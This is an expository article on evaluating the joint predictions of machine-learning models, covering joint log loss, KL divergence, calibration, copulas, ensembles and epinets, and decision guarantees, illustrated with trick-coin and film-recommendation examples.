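# Testing whether a model's predictions are right jointly as well as one at a time

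## What a joint prediction is and how a model makes one

Many machine-learning models output probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 90% chance that a photograph shows a cat. Developers usually check these one at a time. But many questions concern several outcomes together, such as whether it will rain on both days of a weekend, and the separate probabilities are not enough to answer them. If each day has a 50% chance of rain, the chance of rain on both days could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A joint prediction gives a probability for every combination of outcomes. Statisticians have long worked with such predictions. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed what they describe as the first concrete procedure for evaluating them in neural-network classifiers.

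Their illustration uses two coins. One is fair, and the forecaster knows it. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, each equally likely, and the forecaster does not know which. For a single flip, both coins get the same prediction of 50:50. For two flips of the same coin, the predictions come apart:

| | Second flip heads | Second flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, first flip heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
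| Fair coin, first flip tails | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trick coin, first flip heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trick coin, first flip tails | 0 | 0.5 |

This matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible and may pick a coin before each flip. Osband and colleagues point out that the best plan is to flip the trick coin first, then keep using it if it lands heads or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over ten flips, this plan averages 7.25 heads, compared with 5 for a player who picks either coin at the start and sticks with it.

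A *marginal prediction* is the set of probabilities a model gives for one outcome at one input (whatever the model receives, such as a photograph), taken alone. The *order* of a joint prediction, written τ (tau), is the number of outcomes it covers. A marginal prediction has order 1, and the table above has order 2. *Dependence* is the part of a joint prediction that its marginal predictions do not determine. Without dependence, every cell of the table is a product of marginal probabilities, as with the fair coin's 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Correlation* is one measure of dependence, and it is 0 for the fair coin's flips and 1 for the trick coin's.

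Ten yes/no outcomes have ten marginal probabilities but 1,024 combinations, so the marginals leave much of the joint prediction open. Two predictions with the same marginals can differ by a factor that grows quickly with the number of outcomes considered together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One gives heads a probability of 2/3 on every flip, independently. The other thinks the coin has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3. Both give a single tail a probability of 1/3, but for ten tails in a row the first gives 1 in 59,049 and the second still gives 1 in 3.

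(The word "joint" has a different meaning in some neighbouring work. *Position* (2026) uses "joint distribution" for an input together with its own label, which has nothing to do with several outcomes going together.)

### Log loss, KL divergence and calibration

*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5 and 2.303 if it was 0.1. *Joint log loss* applies the same formula to the probability of a whole combination of outcomes. If two flips both land heads, the joint log loss is 1.386 nats for the fair coin's table, which gave that combination a probability of 0.25, and 0.693 nats for the trick coin's table, which gave it 0.5. Many papers call the expected value of this loss cross-entropy.

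*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra expected log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If a model uses the fair coin's table to predict two flips of the trick coin, its expected log loss is 1.386 nats. The right table would give 0.693, so the KL divergence is 0.693 nats. The same comparison at order 1 gives zero. KL divergence is also asymmetric. Using the trick coin's table for the fair coin gives an infinite divergence, because the fair coin's two flips differ half the time and the table assigns that zero probability. The KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its own marginals is called *total correlation*. It is zero only under independence, and it is 0.693 nats for two flips of the trick coin.

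Papers differ on what they take as the truth. Osband and colleagues compare a model with someone who knows the *true process*, the mechanism that generates the outcomes. Wen and colleagues compare it with the *posterior predictive*, the prediction that exact Bayesian inference would make from the prior and the training data. Say the trick coin has two heads. A forecaster with no way of knowing this, who gives two heads a probability of 0.5, falls 0.693 nats short of someone who knows the coin, but matches the posterior predictive. The choice shifts every model's expected score by the same constant, so it does not change how models rank. It does change how to read a score above zero, because a score measured against the true process may only reflect facts the model had no way of knowing.

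*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies among cases with the same prediction. For example, it should rain on roughly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain (Pavlovic 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). The usual summary is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, one sorts cases into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases in its bin. Pavlovic works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. The top bin holds three pictures with an average confidence of 0.867, and the model gets two right, so the gap is 0.2. The error over all the bins is about 0.104.

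A low calibration error can be easy to get. If seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that outputs "cat, 70%" for every picture has an error of zero, as Pavlovic notes. Binning can also hide mistakes in opposite directions, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) raises. If a bin holds equal numbers of 0.62 and 0.68 forecasts, and their true frequencies are 0.72 and 0.58 respectively, the bin's calibration error is zero. Neither problem concerns dependence, which calibration on single outcomes misses even with unlimited data and no bins. A 50:50 forecast is perfectly calibrated for single flips of many fair coins and also of many trick coins.

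### Where dependence comes from

Wind speeds at two nearby weather stations rise and fall together because the same weather passes over both. Even someone who knew the local climate perfectly would predict them as linked. Flips of the trick coin are linked in the forecaster's predictions only because the forecaster doesn't know that the coin has two heads. Once the forecaster learns this, every flip is certain, and seeing one no longer changes the prediction for the next.

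Reliability engineers have names for this distinction. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* studies fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. It separates "objective" dependence between the failures themselves from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between estimates of their uncertain probabilities. In its example with six component failures, both kinds made a significant difference to the probability of system failure, but objective dependence, where it was present, was likely to have a much larger effect. This is only one small example, but it is a reason not to assume that outcomes are dependent mainly because of the forecaster's ignorance.

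The machine-learning papers above mostly study dependence that comes from ignorance. In the set-up of Wen and colleagues, labels are independent once the inputs and the true process are fixed, but future observations are still dependent for a forecaster who doesn't know the true process. Weather forecasting also has to deal with physical links. You can't tell from a joint table which source produced the dependence. Two stations that were always windy together or calm together, half the time each, would have exactly the same table as the trick coin.

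Dependence through ignorance is closely tied to the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the true process, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness that remains even when the true process is known. Uncertainty about the trick coin is all epistemic, while uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, using a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. Suppose a network predicts 50:50 for the label a random person would choose. It may have learned that people split evenly, or it may have seen too few examples to tell. Asking it to predict two people's labels for the same drawing separates these cases. If it has learned that people split evenly, hearing the first label leaves its prediction for the second at 50:50.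 If everyone labels the drawing alike and the network only lacks the data to tell which label they use, the first label determines the second.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coins suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define it by whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty, so it depends partly on the modeller's situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a fair coin's flip becomes more predictable to someone who knows its full physical state. The two kinds also mix in practice. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited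 records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call machine-learning researchers' use of the two terms incoherent. Different papers attach different mathematical quantities to the same word, and a popular formula for the "epistemic" part can be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Joint predictions avoid some of this dispute. A table for two flips gives a definite prediction for the second flip given the result of the first, and researchers can check that prediction without first agreeing on what to call the uncertainty.

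### How models produce joint predictions

An ordinary classifier maps one input to one set of probabilities. It has no built-in way to make a joint prediction, but we can always multiply its marginals. This treats the outcomes as independent, so a classifier that outputs 50:50 can reproduce the fair coin's table but not the trick coin's, however well we train it.

To get dependence, a model needs more than one hypothesis about the true process. An *ensemble* has them in the plainest form: several separately trained networks whose predictions one averages. The order of the steps matters. One picks a member, multiplies its probabilities across all the inputs, does the same for every other member, and only then averages. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with outcomes y₁ and y₂, and with z standing for the choice of member:

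P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z) ]

Each further input adds one more factor inside the brackets.

Take two members. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both inputs, and the other gives it 0.1 on both. The average is 0.5 on each input, so the product of the marginals is 0.25 for two yeses. The average of the products is different:

- yes and yes: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41
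- no and no: also 0.41
- yes then no: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.09
- no then yes: also 0.09

The correlation between the two answers is 0.64. After a first yes, the probability of a second is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because the first yes raises the weight on the first member from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Compared with the log loss of 1.39 nats under independence, the dependence lowers the loss to 0.89 when the two answers match but raises it to 2.41 when they differ.

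Averaging the members' probabilities first and multiplying afterwards gives 0.25 from the same networks. This mistake is easy to make because averaging the members' probabilities for a single input is the standard way to use an ensemble, as *JUCAL* (2026) describes it. Forecasts over time need the same care. The weather model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses one ensemble member for all the time steps of a simulated trajectory.

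The dependence comes from how the members disagree. If they agree on every input, the formula reduces to a product of marginals. If one member gives 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, and the other gives the reverse, the marginals are still 0.5, but the joint probability of two yeses is only 0.09. The quality of an ensemble's joint predictions therefore depends on how much its members vary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that members which converge to very similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

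*Dropout* gets its hypotheses from a single network by switching off a random subset of its units, so each pattern of switched-off units, or mask, acts as a different network. In *BatchBALD*, a method for choosing which data to label next, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) had to hold each mask fixed across all the inputs to capture the dependence between them. With a fresh mask for every input, the draws are independent and the average of products becomes a product of averages. When they scored inputs one at a time, they let the masks vary because the extra noise usually helped.

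Osband and colleagues describe all of these methods as forms of an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input z, the epistemic index. One draws z at random from a fixed distribution and holds it constant across the other inputs. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) represents an ensemble of K networks by making z a whole number from 1 to K, with each value equally likely. If the output doesn't depend on z, the predicted outcomes are independent. If the output switches from one answer to the other when z changes sign, the joint prediction can match the trick coin's table. When z has too many values to go through, one averages over a sample of them, which introduces some sampling error.

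The frame is useful because z need not select a whole separate network. Ensembles require so much computation that in practice they are often limited to ten members or fewer. Osband and colleagues designed the *epinet*, a small network that takes z and the internal features of a large base network as input, and adds its output to the base network's. The base network runs only once per input, however many values of z are tried. Part of the epinet, called the prior network, keeps its random starting weights and makes the output vary with z before any training. The trainable part learns to correct this variation where there are data, but much of it can remain elsewhere. Training uses ordinary marginal log loss, even though the epinet is meant to produce joint predictions. Osband and colleagues prove that in a simple linear case with Gaussian noise and a suitably randomised squared loss, the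 procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer as z gains dimensions. They call this result a sanity check, and it does not establish that the same holds for deep networks.

Much of the dependence in an epinet therefore comes from a prior network that somebody chose. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice matters by training epinets with different prior networks on simulated functions of between 1 and 64 input dimensions. The epinets had similar marginal log losses but different joint log losses, and the best joint log losses came from a prior network that had first been trained to imitate random functions. The test favoured this network because the test functions came from the same family as the ones it had imitated, and people working on real problems seldom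 have such a good guess about the true function.

A *sequence model*, such as a language model, makes joint predictions without separate hypotheses. It predicts each outcome given the ones before it, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the joint probability. For two heads from the trick coin, that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For two yeses in the ensemble example, it is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the same as before. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, likewise write joint log loss as the sum of the log losses on each outcome given the earlier ones. For the two yeses, that is 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89 nats. In principle, a single sequence model can represent any dependence, but only among outcomes in its sequence. If a language model is run twice on the same question and the second run doesn't include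 the first answer, the two answers are independent draws, and their joint probability is again a product of marginals.

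## Why accuracy and calibration on single predictions cannot reveal dependence

A classifier makes marginal predictions p₁, …, pₙ on n test inputs with recorded labels y₁, …, yₙ. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs for which the most probable class under pᵢ matches yᵢ. Calibration error and average log loss also depend only on these predictions and labels.

If two models make the same marginal predictions and are tested on the same data, their accuracy, calibration error and average log loss are equal, however much their joint predictions differ. These scores depend only on the marginal probabilities and the outcomes, which are the same for both models. The scores are equal on every test set, so more data can't separate the models. The same is true of the Brier score (the squared gap between stated probability and outcome) and any other score that takes one input at a time.

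The test data may still contain plenty of evidence about dependence. If someone flips each of a thousand trick coins twice and the two flips of every coin match, anyone who looks at the pairs will notice. But a forecaster who knows about the trick and one who thinks the flips are independent both get an average log loss of 0.693 nats on the 2,000 flips, because the calculation doesn't use information about which flips came from the same coin.

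Continuous outcomes such as temperatures have the same problem. Forecasters check their calibration with the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, the probability that the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. For a calibrated model, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that passes this check on each outcome separately, although its samples plainly differ from the real data in how the outcomes vary together.

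### Sklar's theorem

For continuous outcomes, there is an exact description of what the marginals leave open. Write F₁(x₁) for the probability that the first outcome is at most x₁, and F(x₁, …, x_d) for the probability that all d outcomes are at most their respective values. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, gives the usual statement of Sklar's theorem. Every joint distribution has a function C such that

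F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

C is a *copula*, a joint distribution of d numbers that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If all the outcomes are continuous, C is unique and describes how the true PIT values depend on one another. Checking these values one at a time gives no information about C.

By the theorem's converse, which matters more here, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals. Correct marginals therefore place no constraint on the copula. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gives a simple example with two joint distributions of two normally distributed outcomes, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the outcomes is ρ in one distribution and −ρ in the other. Every check on single outcomes gives the same result for both distributions, but the slope of the regression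 line changes sign. If ρ is 0.5, both outcomes are above average one time in three under the first distribution and one time in six under the second.

Riasat also proves that two distributions with identical marginals can have covariances that are arbitrarily far apart. The proof relies partly on increasing the variance of the outcomes, as Riasat acknowledges, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Correlations can never differ by more than 2. Comparing correlations would catch the flipped sign, but not every error. Riasat points to copulas that differ in how often extreme values occur together, which comparing covariances isn't designed to detect.

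For discrete outcomes such as coin flips and class labels, the copula is not unique. Code tails as 0 and heads as 1. For a 50:50 flip, F₁ takes only the values 0, ½ and 1, so the whole table for two flips depends on the copula at a single point, C(½, ½), which is the probability of two tails. That probability is ¼ for the fair coin and ½ for the trick coin. Many copulas agree at that point, so the table does not determine which one to use. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to define first when two tables have the same dependence and then choose one standard table to represent each group.

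Geenens thinks a different problem is more serious. For continuous outcomes, the copula describes dependence separately from the marginals, but for discrete outcomes it is tied to them. Geenens therefore proposes to extract the information about dependence and reshape it into a table with evenly spread marginals, called a discrete copula, which no longer depends on the original ones. The marginals also limit how much dependence is possible, though they don't determine it, and the limits are tighter when the marginals are confident. Suppose two yes/no outcomes each have a 90% chance of yes. The chance of two yeses is then at most 90%, and it is at least 80% because the chance of one or more noes is at most 20%. That range is much narrower than for the two days with a 50% chance of rain. None of this affects the proof about accuracy and calibration, which doesn't use copulas and holds for any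 kind of outcome.

### Joint log loss and the chain rule

A test for dependence has to use the probability that the model gave to a whole combination of outcomes. Wen and colleagues define the log loss of order τ as

L(τ) = −E[ ln P̂(Y₁, …, Y_τ | X₁, …, X_τ) ]

Here P̂ is the model's joint prediction for the outcomes Y at the inputs X, and E is an average over everything random, including the training data, the trained model and the test cases. The expected KL divergence of order τ compares P̂ with a reference prediction P for the same outcomes:

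D(τ) = E[ KL(P ‖ P̂) ]

At order 1, these are the ordinary marginal scores. Wen and colleagues also prove that a small D(τ) limits the loss from using the model to make a decision about those τ outcomes.

The joint log loss for the ensemble's two yeses was a sum of log losses on single outcomes, and this holds in general. By the definition of conditional probability, P̂(y₁, y₂) = P̂(y₁) × P̂(y₂ | y₁), and the same step works for each further outcome. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

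−ln P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = −ln P̂(y₁) − ln P̂(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln P̂(y_τ | y₁, …, y_τ₋₁)

By the *chain rule*, the joint log loss is a sum of terms, each of which is the loss on one outcome after the model has updated on all the earlier ones. The total is the same for any order of the outcomes. If a model treats the outcomes as independent, earlier outcomes don't change its later predictions, so the joint log loss is the sum of the marginal losses. The same rule gives a language model's loss on a whole text.

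Kirsch and colleagues conclude from the chain rule that neither marginal nor joint log loss is always preferable. Marginal log loss measures how well a model will do if it stays fixed after training, and joint log loss measures how well it will do if it adapts to new data as they arrive. This distinction is helpful, but it leaves out decisions that depend on several outcomes at once without any learning in between, such as whether to go camping for a weekend.

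A less extreme coin than the trick coin shows the updating better. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) uses coins whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After n flips with h heads, the exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ten heads in a row therefore have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, for a joint log loss of 2.40 nats. A forecaster who predicts 50:50 on every flip has a joint log loss of 6.93 nats on the same sequence.

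But the forecaster who updates doesn't always have the lower loss. The exact Bayesian probability of any particular sequence with five heads and five tails is 1/2,772, so the loss is 7.93 nats, one nat more than from predicting 50:50 on every flip. Predicting dependence correctly lowers the loss on average, but a single batch can easily favour the wrong model.

### The cost of ignoring dependence

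How much does a model lose on average if it multiplies its marginals? Call its marginals Q₁, …, Q_τ, and let P be the correct joint prediction, with marginals P₁, …, P_τ. Multiplying and dividing by the correct marginals gives

ln [P / (Q₁ ⋯ Q_τ)] = ln [P / (P₁ ⋯ P_τ)] + ln (P₁ / Q₁) + … + ln (P_τ / Q_τ)

Averaging both sides over outcomes drawn from P turns the left side into the model's KL divergence from the correct prediction. The first term on the right becomes the total correlation, and the others become the KL divergences of the separate marginals. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves this for the case where all the Q's are the same, and the same algebra works if they differ. If the marginals are correct, their terms vanish, and the model loses exactly the total correlation. No choice of marginals can reduce the loss further, because a KL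 divergence is never negative.

By the chain rule, the loss on the trick coin can be added up flip by flip. Both forecasters lose ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats on the first flip. After that, the one who knows the trick predicts every flip with certainty and loses nothing, while the independent one loses another 0.693 nats per flip. Over τ flips, the independent forecaster's excess loss is (τ − 1) ln 2.

For the coin with a uniformly distributed bias, the second flip matches the first with probability 2/3. Predicting 1/2 instead costs 2/3 × ln(4/3) + 1/3 × ln(2/3) = 0.057 nats. The cost per flip then rises as the earlier flips reveal more about the coin. In general, all numbers of heads from 0 to τ are equally likely, and so are all the orders in which a given number of heads can appear, which leads to an excess of

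τ ln 2 − ln(τ + 1) − (average of ln C(τ, k) over k = 0, …, τ)

where C(τ, k) now stands for the number of ways to place k heads among τ flips.

| Order τ | Excess loss, trick coin (nats) | Excess loss, uniform bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 6.24 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 68.6 | 17.4 |

Because the value at order 2 is small, a test with two flips per coin would need about 130 uniform-bias coins for the expected gap between the forecasters to reach twice its standard error. With ten flips per coin, about 13 coins would be enough.

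These figures assume that every flip in a batch comes from the same coin. Osband and colleagues analyze the case where each flip uses a coin drawn at random from a bag of M coins. If M is much larger than τ, the same coin is seldom drawn twice, and the excess loss is at most of order τ³/M. For ten draws from a bag of 1,000 uniform-bias coins, the excess is about 0.0025 nats, compared with 1.08 for ten flips of one coin. Joint log loss can therefore be nearly as poor at detecting dependence as marginal log loss when the test inputs are mostly unrelated.

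Wang, Sun and Grosse wrote in 2021 that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint log-likelihood scores in practice, so joint scores add little. Wen and colleagues quote this claim and reply that a good joint score, unlike a good marginal score, guarantees good decisions. Both claims can be true, because joint log loss penalises missing dependence only by the total correlation of the outcomes in the test batch, which may be tiny next to the differences in marginal loss.

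### Dependence beyond pairs, and wrong dependence

Testing pairs can also miss dependence. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a third outcome is "yes" if the flips match. Any two of these outcomes are independent, but together they determine the third. A model that treats all three as independent gets every marginal and every pair right, but its excess loss at order 3 is 0.693 nats. The argument about marginals applies at every order, so a score that uses only pairs cannot distinguish models that agree on every pair but differ on the joint distribution of three outcomes.

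Cook gives the milder example of drawing three balls without replacement from a bag that holds two of each of three colours. The total correlation of the colours drawn is 0.248 bits (0.172 nats). The three pairs of draws account for 0.189 bits, and the remaining 0.059 bits, about a quarter of the total, appear only when all three draws are considered together.

The models so far have had no dependence, but a model can also have the wrong kind. For continuous outcomes, *Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) splits the KL divergence between any two joint distributions into the sum of the marginal divergences and a term that compares the two copulas. Only the copula term remains when the marginals are right. When they are wrong, that term also depends on them, so it no longer measures the error in dependence alone.

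The total correlation depends only on the copula. *Mutual information is copula entropy* (2008) proves that it equals minus the copula's entropy, and *Copula Entropy* (2025) adds that the entropy of a joint distribution is the sum of its marginal entropies and the copula's entropy. For two normal outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, the total correlation is 0.144 nats, whatever the outcomes' units. A model with correct marginals loses this much by treating the outcomes as independent. A model that predicts a correlation of −0.5 loses 0.667 nats, over four times as much, so predicting the wrong dependence can be considerably worse than predicting none.

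A lower joint loss does not prove that a model handles dependence better, because better marginals also lower it. If a model's marginal log loss falls by 0.11 nats per outcome, its order-10 loss can fall by about as much as it would on the uniform-bias coin if the model got all the dependence right. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) therefore lists a requirement to measure the value of learned dependence separately from marginal accuracy.

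*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, compares two forecasts built from exactly the same samples for each variable, changing only how the samples combine across variables and times. Any difference in a joint score must then come from the dependence. With log loss, one can similarly compare a model's joint log loss with the loss from multiplying the model's marginals.

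### Two baselines for the same score

Write P̄ for the posterior predictive, the baseline of Wen and colleagues, and P* for the prediction of someone who knows the true process, the baseline of Osband and colleagues in *The Neural Testbed*. For any batch of outcomes,

ln (P* / P̂) = ln (P* / P̄) + ln (P̄ / P̂)

On average, the left side is the Testbed's score and the last term is Wen and colleagues' score. The middle term is the *mutual information* between the outcomes and the true process, given the training data. It measures how much an ideal Bayesian forecaster would learn about the process from the outcomes. Osband and colleagues call this term irreducible because it doesn't depend on the model, and no model that learns about the process only from the training data can avoid it.

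At order 10, the two coins give these scores in nats:

| Coin and forecaster | Joint log loss | KL from posterior predictive | KL from true process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick coin, exact Bayesian | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trick coin, independent 50:50 | 6.93 | 6.24 | 6.93 |
| Uniform bias, exact Bayesian | 5.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Uniform bias, independent 50:50 | 6.93 | 1.08 | 1.93 |

For each coin, the gap between the forecasters is the same in all three columns, because the baseline only adds a constant. The exact Bayesian forecaster cannot improve on its predictions for the uniform-bias coin, but it still scores 0.85 against the true process.

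In the last column, the independent forecaster does worse even though the flips of either coin are independent once we know the true process, and so have zero total correlation. It does worse because its marginals are wrong when measured against the true process. If the coin has two heads, the correct probability of heads is 1, and a forecaster who keeps predicting 0.5 loses 0.693 nats on every flip. The other forecaster also starts at 0.5, but its joint prediction includes the correction it would make after seeing the first flip. Dependence in a prediction can therefore be useful even when the process itself has none.

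On real data, nobody knows the true process or the exact posterior predictive, so only the joint log loss is available. Wen and colleagues therefore describe their KL divergence as a conceptual tool. They note that a test sample gives an unbiased estimate of the joint log loss if one can compute the model's joint probability, which is difficult for some models. Someone who saw only the losses of 5.85 and 6.93 for the uniform-bias coin could tell which forecaster did better, but not that the first one was already perfect.

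### What happens as the order grows

The more outcomes one sees, the more one learns about the process, and in the limit predicting all of them amounts to predicting the process itself. Wen and colleagues state that, under certain technical conditions, D(τ) approaches the KL divergence between the beliefs about the process that exact Bayesian inference would reach from the training data and the beliefs that the model's predictions imply.

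Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the trick coin having two heads and 0.1 to it having two tails, when the correct probabilities are 0.5 each. The KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs is 0.51 nats, and so is the model's divergence from the posterior predictive at every order τ. The independent 50:50 model implies certainty that the coin is fair, which exact inference rules out, and its excess loss of (τ − 1) ln 2 grows without limit as τ increases.

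One of the conditions is that the model's beliefs cover every process that could be the true one. An ensemble has only finitely many members, so it fails this condition whenever the possibilities form a continuum. For example, suppose an ensemble has ten equally weighted members that give heads probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, and it is tested on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At order 10, its joint prediction is almost perfect. But a coin with a bias of 0.6 falls between two members, and after thousands of flips it is clear that neither fits. Mismatches like this eventually add about 0.004 nats per flip to the divergence, on average. That is negligible over ten flips, but the total grows without limit, so the divergence between the beliefs is infinite.

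Wen and colleagues give this as one reason to test at a finite order, where they say the divergence is finite. Strictly, it is finite only if the model gives nonzero probability to every combination that can occur. If every member of an ensemble gave probability 1 to its answers, a single combination that none of them predicted would make the joint log loss infinite even at order 2.

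## What the theorems say about decisions that need joint predictions

In 2021, Wen and colleagues proved several results that connect joint log loss to the quality of decisions, which a loss in nats doesn't measure by itself. The results cover a single choice, then a stream of predictions, and finally repeated choices among actions whose rewards are uncertain.

### A single choice that depends on several outcomes

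Suppose the reward for an action lies between 0 and 1 and depends on τ unobserved outcomes. Someone uses a model's joint prediction to compute each action's expected reward, then takes the action with the highest. Let d be the model's expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive at order τ. Wen and colleagues prove that this person's expected reward is at most √(2d) lower than if they had used the posterior predictive. For d = 0.005 nats, the loss is at most 0.1.

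The proof uses *Pinsker's inequality*. If two distributions have a KL divergence of d, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(d/2), and so do their expected values of any reward between 0 and 1. The model's estimate can therefore be too low for the best action and too high for the chosen action by at most √(d/2) each, for a total of √(2d). The published proof leaves out the error on the chosen action, but it allows twice as much error as necessary on the best action, so the result still holds. The divergence also varies with the training data and the inputs, so the last step uses the fact that the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

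The argument works for any such reward, so one score covers every decision about the same outcomes. The guarantee is weak, though. Making it ten times tighter requires a divergence a hundred times smaller, and it disappears once d reaches 0.5, because the loss can never exceed 1 anyway. The forecaster who ignored the dependence between ten flips of a uniform-bias coin was 1.08 nats from the posterior predictive, so the guarantee doesn't apply. That forecaster's decisions might still be good, because a small divergence is sufficient for good decisions but not necessary.

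Wen and colleagues use a film service to show how a bad decision can come about. The service recommends two films out of four to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. These are the probabilities that the user enjoys each film:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type of user | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

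The service succeeds if the user likes at least one of the two films it picks. Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal probabilities, but users of either type dislike one of them with probability 0.27 and the other with probability 0.5, so there is a 13% chance that they like neither. Films 1 and 2 have lower marginal probabilities, but the user will almost certainly like one of them. A service that multiplied the marginals would estimate its chance of success at about 85% with films 3 and 4 and 75% with films 1 and 2, so it would pick the wrong pair.

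This mistake lowers expected reward by 0.13. The general limit of √(2d) is above 1 here, because the product of the marginals for films 1 and 2 alone is 0.69 nats away from the correct joint prediction. Wen and colleagues concede that the example "labours an obvious point", but it interests them because, as with the trick coin, all the dependence comes from ignorance, here about the user's type.

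### When marginal predictions are enough

If the service earns a fixed amount for each film the user enjoys, the best pair becomes films 3 and 4. The expected number of films enjoyed is 1.23 for that pair and 1 for films 1 and 2. Dependence between the outcomes doesn't affect these numbers, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Marginal predictions are therefore enough whenever the reward is a sum of parts that each depend on one outcome, such as one point for every photograph labelled correctly.

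Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, argue that machine-learning applications more often need separate predictions than joint ones. Their example of a task that needs joint predictions is predicting a student's score when the teacher normalises scores over the whole class. They offer no evidence on how common each kind is, but the claim is plausible for ordinary classification. It is also consistent with Wen and colleagues' result, which covers decisions about a single outcome by setting τ to 1.

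In the model of Detommaso and colleagues, the choice between separate and joint prediction affects the marginals as well as the dependence between predictions. Uncertainty about the network's parameters grows with the distance between the inputs and the training data, so one very unusual input in a batch makes a joint prediction less certain about all the others too.

### Models that keep learning

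A model may need joint information even if nobody ever asks it for a joint prediction. Wen and colleagues consider a model that predicts one outcome, sees what happened, updates and moves on to the next. It can't go back to old data. Its new parameters depend only on its current parameters θₜ, the latest input and outcome, and the time step. Its score is the sum of the KL divergences of its marginal predictions from the posterior predictive. If that sum is at most ε from step t to the end, then

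I(future outcomes; θₜ) ≥ I(future outcomes; all data up to t) − ε

Here I is mutual information conditional on the inputs, with the future outcomes treated as a single joint variable. A model whose marginal predictions are good throughout must therefore keep all but ε nats of the information in the data about the future outcomes jointly.

For example, suppose a forecaster reads a note saying whether a coin is fair or a trick coin, with each equally likely, and then has to predict its flips. The first flip is 50:50 in either case, so a forecaster who records only this marginal prediction and throws away the note loses nothing on that flip. After it, the right probability of a repeat is 1 for the trick coin and 0.5 for the fair one. Without the note, the forecaster can do no better than 0.75, which raises the average log loss by 0.216 nats, exactly the information the note gave about the two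 flips together.

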